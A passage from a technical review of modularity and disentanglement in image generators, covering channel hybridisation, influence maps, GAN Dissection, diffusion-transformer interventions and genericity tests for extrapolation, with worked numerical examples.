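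where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are equal for every natural input and so cancel out. One input gives $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and $y = 1$, and another gives $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ and $y = -1$. Copying only $v_2$ from the second input into the first gives $(1, 3, 1, 1)$ and $y = -1$. The decision flips, and a researcher might conclude that $v_2$ controls it. Copying $v_1$ and $v_2$ together leaves $y$ at 1, which correctly shows that the pair has no effect. Grant and colleagues consider such an exact balance unlikely in practice, but the example shows why the choice of unit matters.

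Groups of neurons may be the wrong unit as well. If $v_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $v_2 = z_1 - z_2$, with both latent variables bounded, neither neuron is a module, and grouping them merges two properties into one. The directions $v_1 + v_2$ and $v_1 - v_2$ could still vary separately, but a search over groups of channels would miss them. Grant and colleagues describe distributed alignment search, which learns a change of coordinates and then swaps values along the new axes. This method needs a hypothesis about which variables the network represents, whereas Besserve and colleagues wanted to find modules without one.

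### The conflict between faithfulness and extrapolation

A faithful change can only produce images that the generator could already make, but it can still help with extrapolation when a new environment differs from the training data only in how often things appear. In the earlier example of cows and camels, 2.5% of the training photographs showed a cow on sand. A generator with separate modules for the animal and the background could use faithful changes alone to put more cows on sand, until the proportions matched those in the new country.

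Besserve and colleagues describe a match between $\mathcal{X}$ and the range of the real data as arguably a major goal of training. If no training photograph showed a cow on sand, a generator that achieved this match exactly could not produce such an image, so under the definitions its animal and background variables could not be separate modules. To combine them in a new way by faithful changes, a user needs an imperfect generator that can already make some images that the data lack. This is awkward because one of the main uses Besserve and colleagues intend is placing objects against backgrounds never associated with them before.

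New images otherwise have to come from unfaithful changes. Besserve and colleagues acknowledge that these may allow extrapolation to unseen data or may produce artefacts, for instance when a very large value in one neuron saturates the neurons after it. In the toy generator, closing only the left eye is unfaithful, but real people wink, so the new image is a correct prediction about faces outside the training data. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ instead set the horizontal positions of the top and bottom halves of the face, the equations are the same and changing $v_1$ alone is unfaithful for the same reason, but the change cuts the face in two. Both changes are unfaithful under the definitions, so the user needs outside knowledge to tell which image is possible.

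In the hair-colour experiment by Besserve, Sun and colleagues, the new images were also unlike the generator's usual output, but the researchers knew exactly which weights they had changed and what the change represented. That seems a safer way to leave $\mathcal{X}$ than giving a channel an extreme value and hoping the later layers still work properly.

Researchers who study how networks work have more reason to avoid unfamiliar internal states. Grant and colleagues tested three common ways of altering the internal values of language models, and all three moved the values away from their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless because the next layer cancels them out. In a small constructed network, however, an alteration changed the decision as intended only by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural input. Grant and colleagues also trained interventions on a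 simulated task to keep internal values close to natural ones, and these interventions transferred better to classes absent from their training. The task was very simple, but the result suggests that unnecessary changes inside the network are best avoided, even when the goal is to handle something new.

### A definition based on symmetry

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) also defines disentanglement without statistical independence, but starts from changes in the world. Its example is an object on a grid that can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour around a circle of hues. An object that steps off one edge reappears at the opposite edge. Each change can be reversed and any two can be made in sequence, so the changes form a mathematical group $G$. It is a direct product $G_x \times G_y \times G_c$, because horizontal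 moves, vertical moves and colour changes do not affect one another.

Let $f$ be the map from states of the world $w$ to a model's representation of them. Higgins and colleagues require that changing the world and then representing it gives the same result as representing it and then applying the corresponding change:

$$f(\gamma \cdot w) = \gamma \cdot f(w) \qquad \text{for every change } \gamma \text{ in } G.$$

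The representation must also divide into parts, one for each factor of $G$, so that a change from one factor alters only its own part. With $N$ positions in each direction and $N$ colours, one solution represents each property as a point on its own circle. The horizontal position $x$ becomes the complex number $e^{2\pi i x/N}$, and the same formula gives one complex number for the vertical position and another for the colour. A step to the right multiplies the first number by $e^{2\pi i/N}$ and leaves the others unchanged. These changes are linear, which Higgins and colleagues treat as a useful extra property. *Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments* (2020) and *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) both adopt this linear version.

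Besserve and colleagues argue that the symmetry definition is a special case of theirs, in which several families of transformations act on separate sets of variables. Their definition also covers irreversible changes, such as setting a channel to a fixed value, which cannot belong to a mathematical group. Under both definitions, rotations of a three-dimensional object about different axes cannot belong to separate parts, because changes to separate variables give the same result in either order and these rotations generally do not.

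The claim of a special case, however, leaves out that Higgins and colleagues require the representation to follow changes in the world, whereas whether something is a module in the other sense depends only on the network. A researcher can look for modules without knowing the true state of the world, but finding one does not show that it corresponds to anything real. In the earlier example of two latent variables that each mixed size and brightness, both variables are modules because each can take any value regardless of the other. Higgins and colleagues would not accept either variable as the part for size. They would accept the diagonal directions that separate size from brightness, since they do not require the parts to line up with individual coordinates.

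Their definition gives this answer only after someone has named size and brightness as the changes to separate. Higgins and colleagues note that a group can often be divided in several ways, some of which mix position with colour, and they assume that a natural division is given. They suggest that an agent could discover one by acting on the world, for example by using gravity to separate vertical movement from horizontal. A generator trained on a fixed set of photographs cannot act on the world in this way.

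## Finding modules by swapping internal values between images

A group of channels is a module when each of its possible values can occur with every value of the rest of the layer. This definition gives no way to find modules in a trained generator, and a layer with 64 channels has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible groups, too many to test. Besserve and colleagues instead measure where each channel affects the image, group the channels that affect the same places, and test the groups by swapping their values between images. The method needs no labels or retraining.

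### Hybridisation

The swap, which they call hybridisation, starts from two independent latent vectors, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The generator makes an image from each. The researcher records the values of the chosen group $E$ for the second image and the values of all the other channels in the layer for the first. Together these form a complete set of values for the layer, which the later layers turn into a hybrid image:

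$$x_{\text{hybrid}} = f_2\big(v_{\text{rest}}(z_1),\, v_E(z_2)\big).$$

If $E$ controls hair, the hybrid should show the first face with the second face's hair.

Both sets of values come from ordinary runs of the generator, so the researcher does not have to work out which values $E$ can take. Only the combination may be new, and if $E$ is a module, the generator could have produced that too, so the hybrid is faithful. Setting a channel to zero or to a very large number may give it a value that the generator never produces.

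Hybridisation also removes correlations. If dark skin usually goes with dark hair in the training photographs, the hybrids pair skin and hair at random. So even with perfect modules, a collection of hybrids can have different statistics from a collection of ordinary images, although the generator could have made every hybrid.

### Influence maps

To see where a group acts, Besserve and colleagues repeat the swap for many pairs of latent vectors and average the size of the change at each pixel:

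$$IM(E) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\big|\,x_{\text{hybrid}} - g(z_1)\,\big|.$$

They then average over the red, green and blue values, which leaves one number per pixel. Taking the absolute value prevents increases and decreases from cancelling out. Suppose a pixel's brightness is $0.6v$, where $v$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Swapping in a value of $v$ from another image brightens the pixel as often as it darkens it, so the average signed change is zero. Two independent draws of $v$ differ by 1/3 on average, so the influence, which uses the absolute change, is $0.6/3 = 0.2$.

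An influence map records where and how much the image changes, but not what kind of change occurs, so a channel for hair colour and one for hair texture could have identical maps. The averaging also works best when the same thing is always in the same place, as in portraits cropped around the face. If a dog could stand anywhere in the picture, the map of a channel that controls its fur would be blurred.

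### Grouping the channels

The search for modules uses one influence map per channel:

1. Smooth each map by averaging over a small window that slides across it.
2. Set the pixels above the map's 75th percentile to 1 and the rest to 0. In an image of 64 × 64 pixels, this keeps 1,024 of the 4,096.
3. Write each map as a row of numbers and stack the rows into a matrix $S$, with one row per channel and one column per pixel.
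4. Choose a number of groups $K$ and approximate $S$ by a product $WH$ of two smaller matrices without negative entries. This is non-negative matrix factorisation.
5. Read each row of $H$ as a template image, and each row of $W$ as the amounts of the $K$ templates in one channel's map. Assign the channel to the template with the largest weight.
6. Hybridise images with each group of channels in turn.

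For a small example, take an image of 12 pixels in a row, so that three pixels survive the threshold in each map. Two channels mostly affect pixels 1 to 3, where the hair is, and two others affect pixels 3 to 5, where the face is. Pixels 6 to 12 are zero in every map, so we can leave them out:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

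We can find these factors by hand. Each column of $S$ is a sum of columns of $W$ with nonnegative weights, so nothing can cancel. The first column of $S$ is zero for channels 3 and 4, so it can only use columns of $W$ that are also zero there. Similarly, the fifth column can only use columns of $W$ that are zero for channels 1 and 2. Since $W$ has two columns, one must be a multiple of $(1,1,0,0)$ and the other a multiple of $(0,0,1,1)$, which determines $H$. The solution is unique up to order and scale. Grouping channels by their largest weights puts channels 1 and 2 in one group and channels 3 and 4 in the other.

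If negative numbers were allowed, the solution would no longer be unique. The templates $(1,1,0,-1,-1)$ and $(0,0,1,1,1)$ would fit just as well, with the hair channels using both equally.

### When the method provably works

Pixels 1 and 5 made the example easy because only one group affects each of them. Proposition 3 of the modularity paper turns this into a general condition. It concerns a simple generator with $K$ groups of neurons. The neurons in group $k$, of which there are at least two, all depend on one latent variable of their own, and the image is a weighted sum of all the neurons:

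$$v_k = \sigma(h_k z_k), \qquad x = \sum_{k=1}^{K} W_k v_k.$$

The latent variables are independent and uniform, $\sigma$ is a strictly increasing function, and the weights are drawn at random from continuous distributions, except that group $k$ has zero weight outside its own region of the image. The regions may overlap, but each must contain at least one pixel that belongs to no other region. Besserve and colleagues give the example of an object on a background, where the borders of the image belong only to the background and the centre belongs only to the object.

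Under these assumptions, each group is a module with probability 1 because no two groups share a latent variable. Factorising the influence maps also recovers the groups exactly. Swapping a single neuron changes every pixel in its group's region and no others, so all the neurons in a group have the same binary map, like the pairs of identical rows in the matrix above. The pixels that belong to only one region then make the factorisation unique.

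Channels can be grouped wrongly when a group has no pixel to itself. Suppose that channels 1 and 2 control the lighting of all five pixels, while channels 3 and 4 still control the face in pixels 3 to 5. The lighting channels now have the map $(1,1,1,1,1)$ and the face channels have $(0,0,1,1,1)$. Using these two maps as the templates would give the right groups. But the templates $(1,1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1,1)$ also fit perfectly, and they give the lighting channels equal weights on both. If we halve the second template and double its weights to compensate, the rule of the largest weight puts the lighting channels in the same group as the face channels. Two properties that occupy exactly the same region, such as the colour and texture of hair, are even harder to separate because their maps are identical.

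The proposition does not cover real generators, where hair hides the background instead of adding to it. It also leaves out correlated properties, because its groups have separate latent variables. It counts every pixel that a channel affects, however slightly, while the practical method keeps only the quarter of pixels affected most. A channel that lights the whole image therefore gets a map no larger than a mouth channel's. The proposition is best read as explaining why the factorisation is a sensible choice, and evidence that the factorisation finds modules in trained networks has to come from experiments.

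### Results on faces

Besserve and colleagues published their experiments in 2020, using generators that are now several generations old. The first was a β-VAE trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. With three groups of channels, the templates corresponded to the background, the face and the hair. Swapping the face channels put the second person's facial features into the first picture without changing the hair or leaving a visible seam. The division was not perfectly clean, since the maps of some channels spread over the regions of several groups.

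To check that three was a reasonable number of groups, the researchers randomly divided the influence maps into three equal parts, A, B and C. They ran the grouping once on A and B and once on B and C, then compared the labels for the maps in B. The two runs agreed on more than 90% of these maps with three groups, but on considerably fewer with four. The templates from the two runs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical. K-means, a standard clustering method, gave less stable groups.

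These figures show that the grouping is repeatable, and 90% is far above what random labels would achieve. However, the two runs shared half of their maps, which makes their templates more similar. Stability alone is also a poor guide to the right number of groups, because a single group would always score 100%. It doesn't show that the groups are meaningful either, since a method that always cut the picture into the same three strips would be perfectly stable. The hybrids are better evidence of meaning, because they exchanged recognisable features.

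The same procedure gave less natural groups in a DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN. Three groups again seemed best, but one combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head, another contained the rest of the face, and the third covered the sides of the image, including hair and background. The hybrids still looked good, but Besserve and colleagues acknowledge that these groups match the causal structure of the images less well. Swapping a group can therefore produce good images even if the group doesn't correspond to a mechanism that could change by itself in the real world.

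BEGAN, a third generator, made sharper and more tightly framed faces. Swapping channels in one layer had little visible effect, probably because the network had more layers, so the researchers swapped matching groups in two successive layers. One group transferred the hair, another the contours of the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and a third the eyelids and the shape of the face. One would hope to see the hair separated from the face, but it is hard to think of a process that would change the eyelids and face shape together without changing the mouth.

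For BEGAN, the researchers also measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). This score runs two collections of images through a trained classifier and compares the means and covariances of the features that it computes. They divided all the scores by the distance between generated and real faces, which therefore equals 1:

| Collection | Distance from ordinary generated faces | Distance from real faces |
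|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generated faces | 0 | 1 |
| Hybrids, first group | 0.036 | 1.022 |
| Hybrids, second group | 0.093 | 1.143 |
| Hybrids, third group | 0.097 | 1.158 |

The hybrids were thus much closer to the generator's usual output than that output was to real photographs. The scores slightly overstate this closeness because FID is a squared distance. A score of 0.097 corresponds to about 31% of the distance between generated and real faces, rather than 10%.

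FID is useful for ruling out obvious damage, but much less useful for identifying modules. A low score shows that the swap has not damaged the images much on average, but a swap with no effect would score zero. FID compares whole collections of images, so it cannot show whether an individual hybrid is faithful. And because hybrids lose the correlations between groups, a higher score might come from unusual but good combinations.

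### Koalas, teddy bears and classifiers

Besserve and colleagues then used BigGAN, which generates pictures of a requested class from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of animals and objects. This let them swap channels between classes. Some hybrids of a cock and an ostrich kept nearly the same bird in the foreground and changed the background. Hybrids of a koala and a teddy bear included a teddy bear in a tree, the sort of new combination they wanted. Others were harder to describe, such as an animal with the texture of a teddy bear and the colour of a koala.

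A teddy bear in a tree is a good test for an image classifier, because most koalas in ImageNet sit in trees and a classifier that relies on the background will get the picture wrong. The researchers reported how four classifiers labelled three randomly chosen hybrids, which they describe as roughly a teddy bear in a koala's surroundings:

| Classifier | Hybrid 1 | Hybrid 2 | Hybrid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
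| ResNet V2 | koala | koala | koala |
| Inception V3 | koala | koala | teddy |
| NASNet | koala | teddy | teddy |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | koala | teddy | koala |

They concluded that NASNet coped best with the change of context, but three images are far too few to rank classifiers. In their larger comparison, Inception-ResNet did better than the others when the swap was made in the middle of the generator. The hybrids also have no true label. If the swapped channels carried some of the koala's colour or shape as well as its surroundings, "koala" would be a reasonable answer. Measuring robustness this way would first require showing that the swap had changed only the background, for example by asking people to label the object with the background hidden.

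### Finding units with labels

Labels can remove some of this uncertainty. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, used a segmentation model, a network that marks which pixels of an image belong to which kind of object. They studied GANs that generate churches, bedrooms, conference rooms and other scenes. For each channel, they enlarged its map of activity to the size of the image, kept the places where it was most active, and measured the overlap with each kind of object:

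$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both regions}}{\text{pixels in at least one of them}}.$$

One channel in a generator of dining rooms matched tables with an overlap of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. The segmentation locates the object in each image, so this method, unlike an influence map, does not need the tables to be in the same place every time.

A channel might be active where there are trees without causing them, so Bau and colleagues also intervened on groups of channels, setting them to zero or to a typical value for the object, and counted how many of the object's pixels disappeared or appeared. They used an optimisation procedure to search for the groups with the largest effect. Turning off a small set of channels removed trees from pictures of churches and left the buildings in place. In conference rooms, turning off 20 of the layer's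 512 channels was enough to remove most people, curtains or windows.

The method finds only concepts that the segmentation model can label. When people described the 512 channels in one layer of a generator of living-room images, they agreed on a word for 201 of them, and the method confidently labeled 154 of those. It had no label for a channel that was active on the white bars above and below some pictures. The influence maps of Besserve's group could detect such a channel because they don't need a predefined set of labels, but a person still has to inspect the resulting group of channels and decide what it represents.

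Finding a channel can be useful even if the channel has no name. Bau and colleagues inspected images by hand to identify 20 channels that caused visible flaws, then turned them off. For images in which these channels were highly active, FID from real photographs fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while turning off 20 random channels left it at 43.17. Human raters judged the repaired images more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time.

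The failed interventions matter most for extrapolation. When the researchers turned off the relevant channels, tables and chairs in conference rooms became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms but hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned that some objects are optional and others define the scene. When they switched on the channels for doors in pictures of churches, doors appeared on buildings in a size and style that matched the wall, but never in the sky or on a tree, because the later layers cancelled the change wherever a door did not belong.

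This is convenient for ordinary editing, because the door fits the building without further work. But someone who wants to simulate a new environment may need a combination that the training data lack, and here the generator has learned to prevent such combinations. The intervention can be faithful, since the original generator could have made an image of a church with an empty sky, and still fail to do what the user wanted. Simulating a new environment therefore requires both finding the channels that control an object and having later layers that can render unfamiliar combinations.

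### Fluorescent hair and stretched eyes

In the fluorescent hair experiment, Besserve, Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by intervening at the very end of the generator, where no later layer could undo the change. They found the channels for hair with the method described above. Before any final rescaling, the output of the last convolution is

$$x = \sum_{i \in \text{hair}} k_i * v_i + \sum_{i \notin \text{hair}} k_i * v_i + b,$$

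where $v_i$ is a channel of the last hidden layer, $*$ stands for sliding the filter $k_i$ across it and $b$ is a constant. They reversed the sign of the weights in the first sum, which gave pink hair. To get green or blue hair, they also exchanged the colours to which these weights contribute.

This intervention alters a mechanism, whereas hybridisation replaces only values, so it is closer to the kind of change that the argument for extrapolation requires. The researchers suggest using such images as extra training data, since a classifier trained on few images of people with fluorescent hair may fail on them.

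Reversing the sign of the weights only partly matches the effect of real hair dye, though. It also reverses any shading that these channels produce, so a strand that was lighter than its neighbours becomes darker. Dye does not turn highlights into shadows. The experiment was an illustration and did not include a comparison with photographs of people with dyed hair, which would show how much this matters. Besserve, Sun and colleagues also point out that the sign reversal depends on how images encode colour. It would not help with a change in shape.

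For shape, they identified a group of channels, spread over several hidden layers, that controls the eyes. To alter only this feature, they stretched the maps of these channels horizontally in one intermediate layer and ran the rest of the network as usual. The resulting faces had oversized eyes, like those of cartoon characters. Stretching every channel in a layer has different effects, which depend on how the network was trained.

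Here the later layers did handle an unfamiliar input, perhaps because each filter processes only a small part of the map, and a small part of a stretched eye still looks like part of an eye. Whether the images are correct extrapolations depends on what we want to predict. They are plausible as cartoons but wrong as pictures of a human population, because eyes do not widen by themselves while the rest of the face stays the same. The researchers had no data from a new environment to test either interpretation.

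### Diffusion transformers

The generators in these studies were VAEs and GANs, but many newer systems are diffusion transformers. A diffusion transformer divides an image into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and updates these lists repeatedly as it removes noise. It also represents the prompt, the user's written description of the desired image, as lists of numbers. A diffusion transformer has no convolutional filters to group, and the same network runs at every denoising step.

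*Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) reports the experiment closest to hybridisation in these models. The experiment generated two images from the same noise with different prompts, and copied a few channels with exceptionally large values from the first run into the second. The resulting image took on properties of the first image's subject and kept the layout of the second. Averaging the two runs often gave an image that resembled only one of them. Without a mask to confine the copied values to the right region, however, the change spread and the images got worse. Isolating the subject therefore required specifying its location in the image as well as the channels.

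Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) tested interventions more thoroughly in *DifFRACT*, working mainly with FLUX.1, a text-to-image generator. They first replaced the units in certain parts of the network by training a second network, called a transcoder, to compute the same output from the same input with many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. These new units, called features, tend to have clearer meanings than the original neurons. The researchers then calculated how much each earlier feature contributes to a chosen later one, and used the resulting graph to decide which features to alter.

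One experiment concerned a baseball bat on a table. Five direct features responded to the words "baseball bat", and five related features responded to words such as "batter" and "glove". In 87.5% of images, suppressing the related features left an object of the right shape that was no longer recognisable as a baseball bat, compared with 27.1% for the direct features. Suppressing the direct features replaced or removed the object in 45.8% of images, compared with 6.3% for the related features. The annotators did not know which features had been suppressed. The two groups differ in their main effect, as one would expect from modules, although each group produced both effects in some images.

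A second experiment is closer to the problem of extrapolation, because it asks for objects in colours that they rarely have, such as a white stop sign. FLUX.1 often makes the sign red anyway. Mazur and colleagues used eight such prompts with 30 random starting points each, and suppressed a feature for redness either alone or together with three others:

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
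|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Redness only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Redness and three that are often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Redness and three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour between the last two rows was not statistically significant, so the main benefit of the graph was that fewer objects were destroyed. A vision-language model that relabelled the images found a smaller gap. The features from the graph destroyed 33 objects, 30 of them in the 30 images of a blue strawberry. Redness seems to be separable from a stop sign but not from a strawberry, at least in this network. If so, whether colour is a module of the generator depends on the object.

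These interventions were also much more extreme than a swap. The researchers multiplied each feature's activity by −80, although this activity is never negative in normal use. A swap would have used values from an image of something white. Many images still survived, which shows that the later parts of the network can work with very unusual inputs. But the destroyed objects are harder to interpret because the interventions were so extreme. Colour and object might be inseparable, or the change might just have been too large.

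In a diffusion model, the effect of an intervention also depends on when it happens. FLUX.1 produced these images in four steps. Suppressing the features for a cat in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, and suppressing them in the last two removed it from none. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, found a related pattern in Stable Diffusion 3.5. They trained a language model to answer questions about the finished image from the generator's internal values partway through. After 6 of the 28 steps, its answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint were nearly as good as they would get, while its answers about textures, clothing and colours improved considerably later. The two results suggest that a search for modules in a diffusion model has to cover steps as well as units, although being able to read a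 property from internal values does not prove that those values cause it.

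## When a fitted model extrapolates as the true process would

A user who changes one part of a generator wants the result to match what would happen if the corresponding part of the real process changed. Swapping channels between images cannot show whether it does, because the generator produces all the hybrids. Besserve, Sun and colleagues studied the problem for a two-stage generator that already fits its training data perfectly. They look for a model that makes the same predictions as the true one for a chosen family of changes, even if the two models differ, and for a way to recognise such a model without knowing the true one.

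### Many pairs of stages fit the same data

The theory treats the real process as a two-stage generator too. A random input $Z$ with a fixed distribution determines an unobserved internal variable $V$, which determines the data:

$$X = f_2(V) = f_2(f_1(Z)).$$

The true pair is $(f_1^*, f_2^*)$. Both of its stages are mechanisms, so either could change while the other stayed the same. But the training data contain only $X$, and many pairs may produce exactly the right distribution of $X$. These pairs form the solution set. If it contained only the true pair, a model with a perfect fit would also predict every intervention correctly.

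There are two reasons why it usually contains more. The data may not determine the function from $Z$ to $X$, as in the earlier example of two generators that mixed size and brightness differently but made the same images equally often. Besserve, Sun and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the data do determine the whole function, a condition they call functional identifiability. Even then, a change in one stage can be undone in the next. For any invertible map $\omega$,

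$$f_2 \circ f_1 = (f_2 \circ \omega) \circ (\omega^{-1} \circ f_1).$$

If the model can represent both new stages, the new pair fits as well as the old one. This happened with $v = 3z$, $x = 2v$ and its rival $v = 2z$, $x = 3v$, where $\omega$ multiplies by 1.5.

Proposition 1 concerns models whose stages are invertible, as in a normalising flow, a generative model built from invertible functions. If the truth is also functionally identifiable, the solution set is exactly the set of pairs we get by inserting some $\omega$ in this way. Any solution satisfies $f_2 \circ f_1 = f_2^* \circ f_1^*$, so we can take $\omega = f_1^* \circ f_1^{-1}$, and then $f_1 = \omega^{-1} \circ f_1^*$ and $f_2 = f_2^* \circ \omega$. The maps $\omega$ also form a group. The proposition describes the ambiguity but does not reduce it. The layers of an ordinary VAE or GAN need not be invertible, so their solution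 sets may also contain other kinds of pairs.

### A perfect fit that fails when the eyes move apart

The main example in the paper is a toy generator of eyes. $Z$ is an image with one white pixel at a random position. A first filter $k_1$ turns this pixel into two points a fixed distance apart, and a second filter $k_2$ draws an eye at each point:

$$X = k_2 \circledast k_1 \circledast Z.$$

The symbol $\circledast$ stands for convolution on an image whose opposite edges are joined.

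An example with a single row of pixels shows what can go wrong. Suppose the true $k_1$ has points at positions 0 and 5, and the eye drawn by $k_2$ has brightness 1, 2, 1. In a rival model, $k_1$ has points at 0, 1, 5 and 6, and $k_2$ draws a block of two pixels with brightness 1, 1. The blocks at 0 and 1 overlap and add up to 1, 2, 1, as do those at 5 and 6. Both models therefore draw the same eyes, wherever the first white pixel lies. Now suppose an intervention on the first stage doubles every distance.

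| | True model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Points from the first filter | 0, 5 | 0, 1, 5, 6 |
| Shape drawn at each point | 1 2 1 | 1 1 |
| Resulting image | 1 2 1 0 0 1 2 1 | 1 2 1 0 0 1 2 1 |
| Points after stretching | 0, 10 | 0, 2, 10, 12 |
| Each eye after stretching | 1 2 1 | 1 1 1 1 |

In the true model the eyes move apart and keep their shape, but in the rival model each eye also flattens into a bar, because part of its shape had ended up in the filter meant to control only position. Besserve, Sun and colleagues show a two-dimensional case in which a fitted model reproduces the pair of eyes exactly, but stretching the first filter covers the picture in periodic interference patterns.

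### Extrapolated classes and equivalence

To say in general when two models agree about interventions, Besserve, Sun and colleagues have the user choose a group $G$ of transformations of the first stage. Applying every transformation in turn gives a set of distributions, the model's extrapolated class:

$$\mathcal{M}^G_{(f_1,f_2)} = \{\text{distribution of } f_2((g \cdot f_1)(Z)) : g \in G\}.$$

For the true eye generator and a group $G$ of stretches, the extrapolated class contains pairs of eyes at various distances. A fitted model is $G$-equivalent to the true generator if both have the same extrapolated class. The definition compares whole classes, so it does not by itself require a particular $g$ to have the same effect in both models.

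Every transformation in a group must be reversible, which makes stretching awkward on a grid of pixels, since points would fall off the edge or land between pixels. Besserve, Sun and colleagues therefore use arithmetic modulo a prime number $d$. With $d = 17$, doubling moves a point from position 5 to 10, but moves one from 9 to 1, because 18 divided by 17 leaves a remainder of 1. Multiplying by any whole number from 1 to 16 rearranges the positions and can be reversed. They describe this as an approximation to stretching a continuous axis, though it is clearly a rough one for large distances.

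Their second proposition uses the Fourier transform, which writes a filter as a mixture of waves. The number $\hat{k}(u)$ gives the strength and alignment of the wave with frequency $u$. Convolving two filters multiplies their transforms frequency by frequency, which makes the algebra much simpler. Proposition 2 covers the version of the model with a single row of pixels, and assumes that the transform of the starting pixel's position probabilities is never zero. A fitted model is then equivalent to the truth under stretching if and only if there is a single complex number $\lambda$ such that

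$$\hat{k}_1(u) = \lambda^{-1}\,\hat{k}_1^*(u), \qquad \hat{k}_2(u) = \lambda\,\hat{k}_2^*(u) \qquad \text{for all } u > 0.$$

An equivalent model may, for example, make the points twice as bright and the eyes half as bright, but it cannot move any of the eye's shape into the first filter. Besserve, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that requiring an equivalent model is only slightly weaker than requiring the true one. That is a little disappointing, since equivalence was meant to be a weaker requirement. With a smaller group, more models would qualify, but they would match the true model under fewer interventions.

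### A test that does not require the truth

Nobody can check equivalence directly without knowing the true process. Besserve, Sun and colleagues instead look for a property that the true model should have and that a user can calculate from the fitted model. They choose a function $\varphi$, called a contrast, which summarises the output distribution in one number. They then compare its value for the fitted model with its average after random transformations:

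$$\rho = \frac{\varphi(\text{output of } (f_1, f_2))}{\mathbb{E}_{g}\,\varphi(\text{output of } (g \cdot f_1, f_2))}.$$

The average gives every transformation in the group equal weight. The group is assumed to be compact, which makes this possible, and every finite group is compact. A model is $G$-generic with respect to $\varphi$ when $\rho = 1$, which means that the value of $\varphi$ for its output is typical of the outputs in its extrapolated class.

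By Proposition 3, if $\varphi$ is constant on the true extrapolated class, then every equivalent model is generic, because an equivalent model has the same extrapolated class and a constant equals its own average. A ratio other than 1 therefore rules out equivalence if $\varphi$ is constant, but a ratio of 1 does not prove equivalence. Whether $\varphi$ is constant depends on the unknown true process, so the user has to defend that assumption with outside knowledge.

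For the eyes, a reasonable contrast is the total power, essentially the sum of the squared brightness values. It stays the same when the eyes move apart, unless they overlap. Proposition 4 says that in the one-dimensional model the generic ratio for this contrast is

$$\rho = \frac{\langle P_1 P_2 \rangle}{\langle P_1 \rangle \langle P_2 \rangle},$$

where $P_1(u) = |\hat{k}_1(u)|^2$ and $P_2(u) = |\hat{k}_2(u)|^2$ are the power of each filter at frequency $u$, and the angle brackets denote an average over all frequencies except zero. Besserve, Sun and colleagues call it the spectral density ratio, or SDR. The proposition also states that the true eye generator is generic, and its proof assumes that the eyes are far enough apart. A value above 1 means that the second filter amplifies most strongly the frequencies that are already strong in its input, and a value below 1 means that it favours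 the weak ones.

We can calculate the ratio for the eye example by hand if we include frequency zero, because the average of $|\hat{k}|^2$ over all frequencies is then the sum of the filter's squared weights. The image has a power of 12. The true filters have sums of 2 and 6, so their ratio is 12/(2 × 6) = 1. The rival's filters have sums of 4 and 2, so their ratio is 12/(4 × 2) = 1.5. The ratios differ because stretching leaves the power of the true image at 12 but lowers the rival's to 8.

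When frequency zero is excluded, as in the formal definition, the two ratios are 0.94 and 1.48 for a row of 33 pixels. The true value, 0.94, is slightly below 1 because a few transformations in the group put the eyes on top of each other, which raises the average power in the denominator. A user should therefore expect values close to 1 but not exactly 1, even in a toy example the theory was designed for.

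### Two coordinates worked through

Besserve, Sun and colleagues also use a simpler model in which each coordinate plays the role of one frequency:

$$X = ABZ.$$

$A$ and $B$ are diagonal matrices with positive entries $a$ and $b$, and the coordinates of $Z$ are positive, independent and have a mean square of 1. $B$ is the first stage. With $d = 3$ there are two coordinates, and the group contains only two transformations, one that does nothing and one that swaps the entries of $B$. The generic ratio for total power is

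$$\rho = \frac{\langle a^2 b^2 \rangle}{\langle a^2 \rangle \langle b^2 \rangle},$$

where the brackets now average over the two coordinates.

Suppose the truth is $a = (1, 1)$ and $b = (1, 2)$. The output then has scales $(1, 2)$, the products of corresponding entries, and every pair with the same products fits the data equally well. Here are the truth and two rivals:

| Model | $a$ | $b$ | Output scales | After the swap | Ratio |
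|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Square root | (1, √2) | (1, √2) | (1, 2) | (√2, √2) | 1.11 |
| Reversed | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 1 |

The square-root model splits the scaling equally between the stages and predicts the swap incorrectly. The ratio $\langle a^2b^2 \rangle / (\langle a^2 \rangle \langle b^2 \rangle)$ correctly rules it out because it differs from 1. The numerator is $(1 + 4)/2 = 2.5$, and $\langle a^2 \rangle$ and $\langle b^2 \rangle$ are both 1.5, so the ratio is $2.5/2.25 \approx 1.11$. This model matters because ordinary training tends to select it.

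The reversed model is equally wrong about the swap, but its ratio is 1. Genericity therefore does not guarantee equivalence. In this small case we can see exactly how far it gets us, because

$$\langle a^2b^2 \rangle - \langle a^2 \rangle \langle b^2 \rangle = \tfrac{1}{4}(a_1^2 - a_2^2)(b_1^2 - b_2^2).$$

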